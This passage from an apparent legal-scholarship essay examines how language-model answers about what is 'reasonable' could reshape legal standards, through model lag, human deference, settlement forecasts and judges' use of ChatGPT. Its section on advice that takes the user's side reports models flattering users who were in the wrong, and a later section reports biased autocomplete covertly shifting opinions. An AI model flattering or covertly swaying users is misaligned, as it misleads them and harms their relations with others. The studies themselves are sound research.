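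Both models date from the first year or so of ChatGPT, and far stronger ones have replaced them, so the reversal is poor evidence of how often current models disagree. But the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, whose results Hacohen and Elkin-Koren summarize, also found that models with similar designs and overlapping training text can give different answers. He also found that post-training, or rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, could substantially change the answers.

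Carissa Chen, an economics and law student, ran a much larger test. According to Harvard Law School, which hosted a discussion of the work, Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to sixteen commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. The same product could answer the same question differently a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also affected the answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced whether it called a tomato a vegetable. Chen concludes that models can't yet stand in for an ordinary reader. But where many models agree under many conditions, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, Chen thinks their agreement may reflect a meaning people share.

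This instability may be worst on close questions, which could explain why the models were still nearly unanimous on 24 hours. A yes-or-no answer flips whenever a small influence pushes the odds past one half, and tomatoes are a borderline case for people too. Answers may vary less when a question has a familiar round number for an answer. The models agreed on the landlord question but people didn't, which suggests that agreement among models is a risky guide to agreement among people.

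The gap between what people believe and what is true looks narrower for reasonableness than for the temperature of the sun. People's beliefs don't affect the sun, but ordinary people's beliefs are part of the content of many legal standards, so a survey of them measures at least part of the standard. A model is a substitute for that survey, and researchers can test how good a substitute it is for each question. Patel and colleagues' figures indicate that it is sometimes a good one, as for traffic stops, and sometimes clearly not, as for immigrant detention.

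### What each error would do inside the loop

For a court deciding one case, all these errors are simply inaccuracies. In a loop they have different effects. Write R(t) for the average independent judgment at time t, and M(t) for the answer a model gives at that time. Then

M(t) = R(t − a) + b + e,

where a is the effective age of the text behind the answer, b is a constant bias, and e is an error that changes with the wording of the question and the version of the model.

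A constant bias in models' judgments shifts the standard in one direction. Suppose people independently think six months is a reasonable limit on how long a former employee can be barred from joining a competitor, but models recommend twelve and employers adopt that figure. The bias is six months, and each employer who follows the advice moves ordinary practice toward longer restrictions.

Too little spread in a model's answers makes people's behavior more uniform when thousands of them each apply the average to their own case. A landlord whose tenant works nights and a landlord whose tenant is away until June might sensibly give different notice, but they stop doing so if both receive the answer "24 hours". The lack of spread is in a sense not an error, because an instrument that measures the average should give the same reading every time.

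The changeable error e is bad for courts but less dangerous in a feedback loop. If neighboring stores word their questions differently and get different answers, their managers' mistakes partly cancel, as they did before chatbots. But a new version of a popular model can change the answer for everyone at once.

Training on old text can leave a model's standard behind current expectations. If the notice tenants expect rises steadily from 24 hours to 36 over ten years, or 1.2 hours a year, a model whose text is on average five years old will be six hours behind. The delay is longer than the training cutoff suggests, because the cutoff marks the newest text the model learned from and most of the text is older. The delay causes no error when expectations are stable, so a test on settled norms would not detect the problem.

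Arbel calls this "democratic lag" and asks whether anyone should judge negligence in 2025 with a model trained before the pandemic or the #MeToo movement. Arbel recommends labeling answers with the model's cutoff date and avoiding models where attitudes are changing fast. The second recommendation is sound but hard to follow, because a manager asking about floor checks has no particular reason to know that opinion on them has started to change, and the chatbot's answer looks the same either way.

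The argument that there is a lag is stronger than the direct evidence of its size. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite an image generator that in 2022 showed women in only 3% of its pictures of judges, when women made up over a third of American judges. Old text and pictures probably contributed, but a system that favors common patterns would exaggerate a majority even if its data were current. The medians in Patel and colleagues' study also can't separate bias from lag, because the study compared people and models at about one time.

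A researcher could test whether the models' errors come from lagging behind changes in people's answers or from a constant bias by repeating the human survey over several years. If lag is the cause, the errors should be largest on the questions where people's answers have changed fastest, and the models' answers should resemble the ones people used to give. A constant bias would be just as large on questions where people's answers had not changed. Retraining on newer text shortens the lag, at least if people, not earlier models, wrote that text.

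### Why average conduct is tempting

A tool that measures a standard accurately can still change it by making one interpretation easier to apply than the others. In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) considered what would happen if a machine, instead of a jury, decided whether a defendant was negligent. Lawyers usually assume that standards are hard to automate because they give a programmer no procedure to follow. Sheppard points out that their vagueness also allows many interpretations, some of which are close to formulas. People who want to automate the law have a reason to prefer those interpretations.

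On this account, when automation arrives depends on the pace of technology, what people expect to gain, and how far they will bend the law to suit the machine. Sheppard observes that a society content to settle its disputes by spinning a wheel of fortune could automate its courts immediately. A far less absurd way to bend negligence law is to define reasonable conduct as average conduct. Sheppard regards that as a fringe reading of the law, but a tempting one because a system that applies it would be comparatively cheap to build.

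In the formula for the mixed account, adopting this reading raises w, the weight on what people typically do. With w at one third, a typical overrun of $2,500 and an ideal one of $1,300 gave a reasonable overrun of $1,700. With w at two thirds, the same figures give $2,100. The standard also becomes more sensitive to errors in measuring what is typical. If a model overstates the typical overrun by $600, the reasonable figure rises by $200 when w is one third and by $400 when w is two thirds.

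Sheppard expected better technology to make the mainstream interpretations practical again, and language models seem to bear this out, since asking one for a moral argument is no harder than asking it for an average. The moral argument is harder to check, however. Researchers can check a claim about what people think against a survey, as Arbel and Patel and colleagues did, but no comparable data exist on what people ought to do. Judges who insist on tested evidence will therefore mostly get evidence about the descriptive part of the standard.

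Judges now say that "no reasonable person" could think something when they are really making a moral choice. Arbel hopes that a cheap estimate of public opinion would force them to admit this and give reasons. Some judges may do so, but others will follow the estimate to avoid having to justify a departure from it, giving it more weight than Arbel intends.

In Sheppard's view, replacing jurors would deprive citizens of a long-valued way to deliberate and take part in government, whichever interpretation the designers chose. In a feedback loop, it would also remove people whose judgments could show that the machine had gone wrong.

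### Checking models against people

Arbel recommends checking models against surveys and focus groups whenever the stakes are high, although much of the appeal of models is that they avoid the expense of asking people. By one estimate from 2004, each survey cost the federal government $65,000. A federal agency that wants to question ten or more members of the public also needs approval from the White House budget office, which involves a 60-day comment period. Mock trials cost private litigants from a few thousand dollars to $60,000.

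As a result, agencies delay surveys, and human data also become outdated. Arbel recounts that the Federal Trade Commission relied on a 25-year-old survey when it reviewed its rules on "Made in the USA" labels in 2020. A language model with data five years out of date would have been more current.

But a simple survey can cost far less than $65,000. Patel and colleagues recruited 500 people online and paid them an average of $12.57 an hour for an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds. Participants received about $700 in total, not counting the platform's fees and the researchers' time, so cost is hardly an obstacle to asking people twenty-five questions about reasonable amounts.

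Surveys of that size can also detect fairly small changes. If people's answers about a landlord's notice have a standard deviation of 12 hours, a survey of 250 people estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.76 hours. A difference of roughly two hours between two such surveys would be unlikely to arise by chance. If expectations were rising by 1.2 hours a year, researchers could detect the change in about two years. A model trained on five-year-old text would be six hours behind.

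It is harder to find people whose answers are independent of AI. Patel and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, and judges give jurors similar instructions, but these can't remove what someone has already learned from a chatbot, or from a landlord who consulted one. Juries are also an imperfect measure of opinion because few cases reach them and lawyers on both sides influence who serves and what jurors hear.

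Surveys from before chatbots are therefore valuable as a baseline. Thirteen of the questions that Patel and colleagues used come from Tobia's 2018 study, which surveyed more than two hundred people four years before ChatGPT appeared. Asking those questions again would show how much people's answers have changed since then. To learn how much of that change came from chatbots, researchers would also need to know how readily people change their minds when a model gives them an answer.

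## How people adjust their own judgments to a model's answers

Suppose a landlord thinks 12 hours' notice is enough before entering an apartment, and the tenant thinks 36 hours is fair. Both ask a chatbot, which answers 24. A simple formula for what happens next is

new judgment = (1 − k) × old judgment + k × model's answer,

where k is the weight a person gives the model, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who adopts its answer. If k is 0.3 for both, the landlord moves to 15.6 hours and the tenant to 32.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 24 hours to 16.8. Their average stays at 24 only because the chatbot's answer happens to equal it. If the chatbot had answered 48, the gap would have shrunk just as much, but the average would have risen to 31.2.

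When the adviser is another person, k, the weight people give to the advice, is usually about 0.2 to 0.3, according to research that *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites. People might give an AI's advice more or less weight, and the change in their judgment might fade after the conversation ends. The formula also assumes that everyone hears the same answer, which often isn't true.

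### A slight bias that grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built a small version of the loop in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, fifty people saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network, a much simpler system than a chatbot, on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

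The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight excess of "sad", it called every set sad. If the labels are otherwise random, a network predicts them best by always giving the more common one. People's answers about reasonable amounts are inconsistent too, which may partly explain why nearly all the models Patel and colleagues tested gave 24 hours as the landlord's notice.

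Fifty new participants then worked alongside the biased network. On their own, they had called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". In each of the next 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers also drifted, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, closing about three quarters of the gap between their starting rate and the network's.

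Another fifty participants did the same task with human partners. Like the network, these partners had studied the original answers, but they called only 55% of the sets sad. The participants switched to their partner's answer in 11% of disagreements, and their first answers didn't drift.

Since the human partners were less biased than the network, this comparison doesn't show whether people learn more readily from a machine. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran the experiment twice more with false labels.

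| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| Network | A person | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People | A person | 11% | No reliable change |

The AI label alone doubled or nearly tripled how often participants yielded to the answers they were shown. It even shifted participants toward answers that had no effect on them when they knew the answers came from people.

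People gave the machine much less weight in another task. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving right, and one of the programs they worked with overestimated it by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by two points, or by five in a follow-up with more practice, which puts k between 0.08 and 0.2. An accurate program improved people's estimates about as much as the biased program distorted them. But participants noticed the accurate program's influence more, so they underestimated how much the biased one had affected them.

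The face and dot tasks have correct answers, so it can be sensible to defer to a machine that seems good at them. Glickman and Sharot's last experiment tested something closer to a social judgment. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. A hundred participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw the generated images, for a second and a half at a time, the share of choices going to white men rose from 32% to 38%, but it didn't rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these effects lasted.

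### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots often adapt their answers to the person asking, whereas the biased network gave everyone the same answer about the same faces. They tend to agree with and flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

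The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of these posts. The writer had hung trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The most popular reply explained that the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of cans as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. On a seven-point scale, participants who received flattering replies rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right than those who received critical ones. They were also 0.5 to 1.4 points less willing to apologize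 or put things right, with the smallest effects in the conversations about real conflicts. Of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% included an apology or admission of fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

These figures compare the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues, who found that people often read neutral replies as approval, had no neutral condition, so the figures don't measure how far flattery moves people from what they would have thought alone. The figures are still strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict changes how people judge their own conduct.

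Flattery could push people's judgments further apart, whereas giving everyone the same answer would bring them closer together. Suppose the landlord and the tenant each describe their dispute over 12 hours' notice to the chatbot. It tells the landlord that 12 hours was perfectly considerate and the tenant that anyone would want 36. Neither has a reason to move toward the other, and if the landlord ends up at 10 hours and the tenant at 40, the gap has grown from 24 hours to 30. This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues heard only one side of each conflict. It is supported by their finding that the flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

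Whether a chatbot narrows or widens disagreement may therefore depend on how people phrase the question. People who ask how much notice a landlord should give will probably all be told "24 hours", but those who describe what they did and ask whether it was all right may be told that it was. Flattery can also keep people from changing what they do. For example, a store manager who is told that the current cleaning schedule is fine has no reason to change it.

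Flattering replies are hard to eliminate because users like them. Participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgments. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, by contrast, the AI label increased the machine's influence, perhaps because people regard machines as experts on counting sad faces but not on quarrels between friends.

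### Moral judgments and political opinions

The best evidence on whether such changes last comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up one version of GPT-4o to argue for deontology, the view that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, and another to argue for utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The 124 participants first judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without AI.

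Lyu and colleagues found that right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking, and people who had talked to the utilitarian version scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian thinking. A difference of 0.90 puts the average member of one group above about 82% of the other. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so about two fifths of the first effect and a quarter of the second had faded. Neither version reduced the kind of thinking it argued against.

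Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalized the principles rather than merely complying with the chatbot. The design doesn't fully support this, because participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time and might have remembered their earlier verdicts. But in a second experiment, the conversations also changed how people evaluated public policies, which is harder to explain by memory. Participants averaged about fifty exchanges each with a chatbot that argued for one principle throughout. A store manager who asks a chatbot about floor checks exchanges only a few messages with it, so the effect of ordinary use is probably smaller.

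A change in people's judgments could also outlast the model by passing from person to person. Levin Brinkmann of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and his colleagues tested this with 1,155 participants and strategies that machines had discovered. According to the German science news service idw, they argue that people keep passing on such a strategy only if it is hard for humans to find, possible to learn and clearly better than the alternatives. Judgments about what is reasonable often fail the last condition, since nobody can see that checking a floor every thirty minutes works better than checking it every forty. If such judgments spread, they probably do so through staff manuals and customers' expectations rather than through visible success.

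Shorter exchanges can also change minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, more than 30% of participants reversed their judgment about a classic dilemma, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, after reading a model's argument against their view. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's agreement with an AI rose by 16.7 percentage points on factual claims and 15.2 points on matters of opinion. People switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases and didn't change their views at all in 22%.

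These figures don't show that people's opinions became more alike. Arguing against each person's view can increase disagreement within a group. If 70 out of 100 people would divert the trolley and 30% of each side change their minds, the split becomes 58 to 42. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots made the opinions of two similar groups diverge. To make a whole population's opinions alike, models would have to argue for the same conclusion to nearly everyone.

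### Changes in wording and changes in belief

An AI writing assistant can change people's opinions as well as their text. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, later published in *Science Advances* (2026), with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant, which the researchers had biased toward one side, suggested how to finish their sentences. Both the essays and the answers to a later survey moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias.

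According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who hadn't used the suggested text. So the assistant changed more than the wording. The result is stronger evidence that opinions shifted than that they became more alike, since they would hardly converge if everyone moved half a point in the same direction.

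The evidence for homogenization is better in creative writing, where researchers usually compare whole collections of texts. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared 427 stories that had each passed through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. When AI handled all six, the stories were more creative than those people wrote without it, but also more alike. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, individual stories mixed more genres as AI took over more of the creative work, averaging 3.45 genres without AI and 4.07 when it did the most. But writers also relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and mystery, so the collection lost material that only one writer could have supplied.

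Researchers who found that real-world creative work was becoming more uniform told PsyPost that the effect seemed to carry over into later tasks done without AI, though they called this evidence preliminary (*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*).

Stories are an imperfect guide to their writers' standards, because two people can write similar fantasy stories and disagree entirely about what a landlord owes a tenant. Still, wording that managers paste into a staff manual can affect a standard even if they don't believe it, because future models may learn from it.

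Even small effects matter because so many people ask. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If 1% of them changed their minds about what a careful doctor should do, that would be 2.3 million people a week, some of whom will later serve on juries.

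### Groups that mix people and models

Most of these experiments pair one person with one machine. In everyday life people also talk to one another, which can restore some of the variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o in grids of twenty-five positions. Every grid began with the same story. In each of twenty-five rounds, participants chose a story from a neighboring position, rewrote it and passed it on.

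In all-AI grids, the stories were the most varied at first but grew more alike, as GPT-4o kept returning to space and other cosmic themes. People in all-human grids kept John, the cat and the key, and their stories were the least varied on average. In grids that were half human and half AI, the stories started about as varied as those in the all-human grids, but gained the most variety and ended as the most varied. A larger, similar experiment, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, again found the most variety in mixed networks. The people in those networks also wrote more varied stories than people who worked only with other people.

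In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups guessed a hidden word using hints about how close earlier guesses were to it in meaning. Groups that mixed humans and AIs got closest to the word on average. Their guesses were about as varied in meaning as those of all-human groups and more varied than those of all-AI groups.

But mixing people with AI had the opposite result in the one experiment that dealt with opinions. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a similar grid to pass along statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. They scored each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for neutral or balanced, and measured disagreement by the variance of the scores. After eight rounds, the variance was 0.45 among people, 0.36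 among copies of the chatbot Grok and 0.20 in the mixed grid, where every "no" statement had disappeared.

Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed grids only once each, and they call the results preliminary. They ran the all-Grok grid twenty-one times, and the confidence interval they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. The gap between 0.45 and 0.20 is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance.

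Gaubert and colleagues found a clearer effect when they changed the instructions. Participants had to pick and rewrite the statement that their group would most likely agree with. When they instead told copies of Grok to give their own opinion, the final variance in all-Grok grids was 0.57 rather than 0.36, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The story experiments asked for creative additions, which reward being different. Asking what ordinary people would accept is much closer to asking what a group would agree with, the instruction that made the Grok copies converge.

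### Learning what others think

The wording of that instruction matters for people too. A participant who is asked what a group would agree with can give a new answer without changing their own opinion about red meat. Someone can also learn from a chatbot that most landlords give 24 hours' notice and still think landlords should give 48. People may have learned something false from Stable Diffusion's pictures about who works as a financial manager, but Glickman and Sharot didn't ask who *should* have the job. Lyu and colleagues did ask what was appropriate, so their results are better evidence that a model can change what people think is right.

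Both kinds of change can move a standard that mixes the typical with the ideal, but not always in the same direction. Suppose a juror believes that stores typically check their floors every 60 minutes and ideally should check every 15. With a weight of one third on the typical, the reasonable interval is 30 minutes. A chatbot then says that thirty minutes is reasonable, which matches the juror's own answer and ought to change nothing. But the juror may misread it:

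| How the juror takes "thirty minutes" | Typical | Ideal | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As what the juror already thought | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| As what most stores do | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| As what stores should ideally do | 60 | 30 | 40 |

The same chatbot answer makes a juror's standard stricter if the juror takes it as a fact about what stores commonly do, and laxer if the juror takes it as advice. A chatbot could avoid this by stating whether it is describing common practice or recommending something.

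### What reduces a model's influence

Warnings have had mixed results. In *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that telling people beforehand that the writing assistant might be biased, or explaining this afterward, didn't reduce its effect on their attitudes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which warnings did help people resist. ChatGPT tried to talk participants out of economic views that most economists reject, and it was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned them that its training data favored the opposing political party. That warning also made participants less likely to accept a view that most economists share. A warning may work better when it gives people a reason to see the model as an opponent, but few people have such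 a reason when they ask about wet floors.

People checking a model's answers can miss more errors when disagreeing takes extra effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. When participants had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. A company that makes managers explain every decision to reject a chatbot's advice, but not decisions to follow it, should therefore expect them to follow it too often.

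Consulting several models helps less than people might expect. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different companies' chatbots gave very similar answers to creative tasks (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*). Combining GPT and Claude in one network restored only part of the variety seen in networks of humans and AI. In Li and colleagues' word game, pairing Google's Gemini with an OpenAI model brought only marginal gains.

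Designing one model to give varied answers looks more promising. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten AI characters produced 300 story plots. People who drew on these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people working without AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) likewise found that an AI that mixed several ways of responding preserved more variety in most settings.

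That works for stories, but it would be a strange way to give advice. If a chatbot told one landlord 12 hours and another 36 for no reason connected with their tenants, it would preserve disagreement, but the disagreement would be arbitrary. It would be better to show the range of opinion, for instance by saying that most people's answers fall between 12 and 36 hours and that longer notice is more common for tenants who work nights. A landlord who already gives 18 hours would then have no reason to change, and one with an unusual tenant would know which way to adjust. The story experiments don't test this kind of answer, so we can only guess at its effect on k.

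People can also do part of the work before the model does. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, having a person plan the stories made them more varied, even after AI wrote and revised them. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* found more variety when people wrote the final text from an AI's ideas than when an AI wrote it from theirs. In both experiments, some human work kept the results from becoming too similar, though the stage at which it helped differed.

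For judgments, the equivalent is to have people write down their own view before they see the model's. A manager who has written "every hour, because the store is quiet" can at least notice when the chatbot disagrees. The written answers also give researchers nearly independent judgments, but only from people new to the chatbot. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before seeing the network's answer in every trial, and after 300 trials these initial answers had moved most of the way to the network's.

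## How litigants and courts turn model judgments into law

A manager who adopts a chatbot's answer changes the practice of one store, but the law changes only when the answer starts to bind people who never asked for it. This can begin long before a judge is involved, as businesses write the answer into their contracts and opposing lawyers negotiate settlements with it in mind. Courts decide what was reasonable only in the few disputes that don't settle.

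### Planning around the answer

Suppose a landlord's old lease promised "reasonable notice" before entry. The landlord asks a chatbot to modernize it, and the new lease promises 24 hours' notice, which turns a standard into a rule. If the tenant complains about a visit, a court will normally enforce the 24 hours without asking what would have been reasonable. Once most leases in a city contain the same clause, it also becomes evidence of custom, so a judge interpreting a lease that still says "reasonable notice" may read it to mean 24 hours too. Gibson's doctrinal feedback similarly works through practices that courts later absorb.

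Whether such planning makes people more cautious depends partly on who gets blamed for bad advice. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) recounts the legal scholar Susan Morse's argument that the maker of commercial tax software has a reason to err on the side of overcompliance, because people will challenge the software when it lets customers pay too little. A government system that decides welfare claims is in the opposite position, because people challenge it when it applies the requirements too strictly.

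A company selling safety advice to grocers would have reason to be cautious, like the maker of the tax software, because a lawsuit after lax advice attracts more attention than a few needless floor checks. But the developer of a general chatbot rarely learns that a store followed the chatbot's advice, and the models that Patel and colleagues tested recommended less spending on car safety than people did. Fear of blame doesn't seem to have influenced that answer much.

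Crootof notes that many companies also use automated processes to resolve customers' complaints. The same kind of system could draft a warranty, advise the customer about it and rule on the refund. If the dispute ends there, no court has a chance to disagree with the ruling.

More model judgments may well enter practice through planning than through courtrooms, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments on AI advice measured changes in people's opinions. A count of staff manuals and contract clauses that came from chatbots would be much better evidence.

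### Settling without a ruling

Whether a lawsuit settles depends largely on how far apart the two sides' forecasts are. Let p be the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, d the defendant's estimate of the same chance, D the damages, and C what a trial would cost each side. The plaintiff expects to gain pD − C from a trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose dD + C and won't pay more. They go to trial if

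(p − d)D > 2C.

Suppose damages are 100 and a trial costs each side 10. The plaintiff puts the chance that the plaintiff wins at 0.7, and the defendant puts it at 0.3. The plaintiff won't take less than 60 and the defendant won't pay more than 40, so they go to trial. If both accept a model's estimate of 0.5, they both do better with any settlement between 40 and 60 than they expect to do at trial, so they settle and no court rules on the standard.

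| What the two sides believe | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own forecasts, 0.7 and 0.3 | 60 | 40 | Trial |
| Both accept the model's 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Settlement |
| Both move 30% of the way to 0.5 | 54 | 46 | Trial |
| Both accept a model's 0.8 | 70 | 90 | Settlement |
| A chatbot flatters each side, 0.8 and 0.2 | 70 | 30 | Trial |

With these figures, the two sides settle once their forecasts are within 0.2 of each other, so each would have to move halfway to the model's 0.5. People usually give another person's advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.3, and at that weight the two sides would still go to trial. If the model flattered each side, their forecasts would move further apart. A model therefore reduces trials only if both sides trust it a good deal and it gives them roughly the same answer.

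A model's estimate can determine a settlement even if it's wrong. If the plaintiff's true chance of winning a claim for 100 is 0.5 but both sides accept an estimate of 0.8, the defendant will probably pay about 80 to settle a claim worth 50. Because the case settles, no court ruling will reveal the mistake.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why the cases that reach judgment are not a random sample. Both sides can predict the outcome of a clear case, so they settle it. Close cases are more likely to go to trial because informed people can disagree about them. If both sides trusted a model's forecast, they would settle many of the close cases too. The remaining trials would involve facts on which models disagree, people who distrust models, and parties who want a ruling for its own sake. An insurer that faces thousands of similar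 claims can pay off the plaintiff whose case might set an expensive precedent and go to trial against a plaintiff with a weaker case. Courts would then set fewer precedents, and litigants with a long-term interest in the law would have more control over which ones.

A forecast can also prevent a lawsuit from starting. Suppose attitudes to privacy at home have changed, and a tenant who sues a landlord for entering on short notice now has a 25% chance of winning 100. With costs of 10, the claim is worth 15. A model trained on older cases, most of which tenants lost, estimates the chance at 5%. On that forecast the claim is worth −5, so the tenant doesn't sue. The case might have changed the law, but it never enters the records used to train the next model.

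Predicting that tenants will lose would keep the legal standard from changing, because it would deter lawsuits that could prove the prediction wrong. Some would still be filed, since organizations that sue to change the law often accept poor odds and some tenants care more about the principle than the money. But ordinary plaintiffs whose lawyers earn a share of the winnings would be easy to discourage.

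### Two judges who asked ChatGPT

The best-known judicial experiment with a chatbot came in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (2024). James Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and he wanted his insurer to cover a lawsuit over a child's injury. The case seemed to depend on whether this work was "landscaping" in the ordinary sense.

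Judge Kevin Newsom started with dictionaries, but they left him unsure whether landscaping had to be natural or decorative. In photographs, the in-ground trampoline didn't look much like landscaping to him, though he couldn't explain why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The definition included paths, fences and water features, and practical as well as decorative purposes, which matched Newsom's own sense of the word. They then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, while Bard's was more equivocal.

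The court decided the case on Snell's insurance application, not the models' answers. Alabama law treats an application as part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom joined the ruling against him and wrote separately to suggest that judges consider models as one tool among several for finding ordinary meaning.

Newsom also wondered whether the second question had been a mistake, and there is good reason to think it was. He could check a definition against dictionaries and his own experience of English, but a "yes" to the trampoline question only gave him a result. He has continued to experiment. Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models a question about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each. The insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse quotes a later passage in which he calls it "myopic"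 to ignore such models.

The other well-known case concerned common knowledge, which is closer to reasonable care. Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car with the windows lowered for an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. The majority in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025) reversed the conviction because the prosecution hadn't shown how hot the car became, and the animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon looked fine.

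Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in such heat for that long would, beyond a reasonable doubt, create a strong likelihood of harm. According to the National Law Review, the reply began "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025) reports that Deahl also noted that ChatGPT could distinguish a hot car from a cold day outdoors. He thought a trial judge could use similar common sense.

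The majority asked ChatGPT whether the car in an earlier case was worth more than $1,000. The answer was that it probably was, but that certainty beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors. The court had ruled much the same way in that case.

The majority also warned more generally about common sense, because what everyone believes about hot cars could be wrong about this one. Their example came from a Department of Energy web page, which suggests that air under trees can be up to 25 degrees cooler than air above nearby blacktop, so a shaded car might have been only 73 degrees inside. The judges didn't rely on this figure, and they acknowledged that a trial might have discredited it. ChatGPT's answer has the same weakness as common sense, since it is decent evidence that people think hot cars endanger dogs but weak evidence about Cinnamon, who showed no symptoms and was in a car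 with open windows.

Neither chatbot's answer became law, because Newsom's question turned out not to matter and Deahl was in the minority. The opinions may still have encouraged other judges, since Deahl referred readers to Newsom's discussion. A third judge in *Ross*, John Howard, wrote separately that his colleagues' queries were good examples of judicial use because neither had delegated the decision to the machine. He worried more about confidentiality. For instance, a judge who uploads briefs to a chatbot might reveal who is hearing an appeal before the court announces it.

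### Whether AI advice anchors judges

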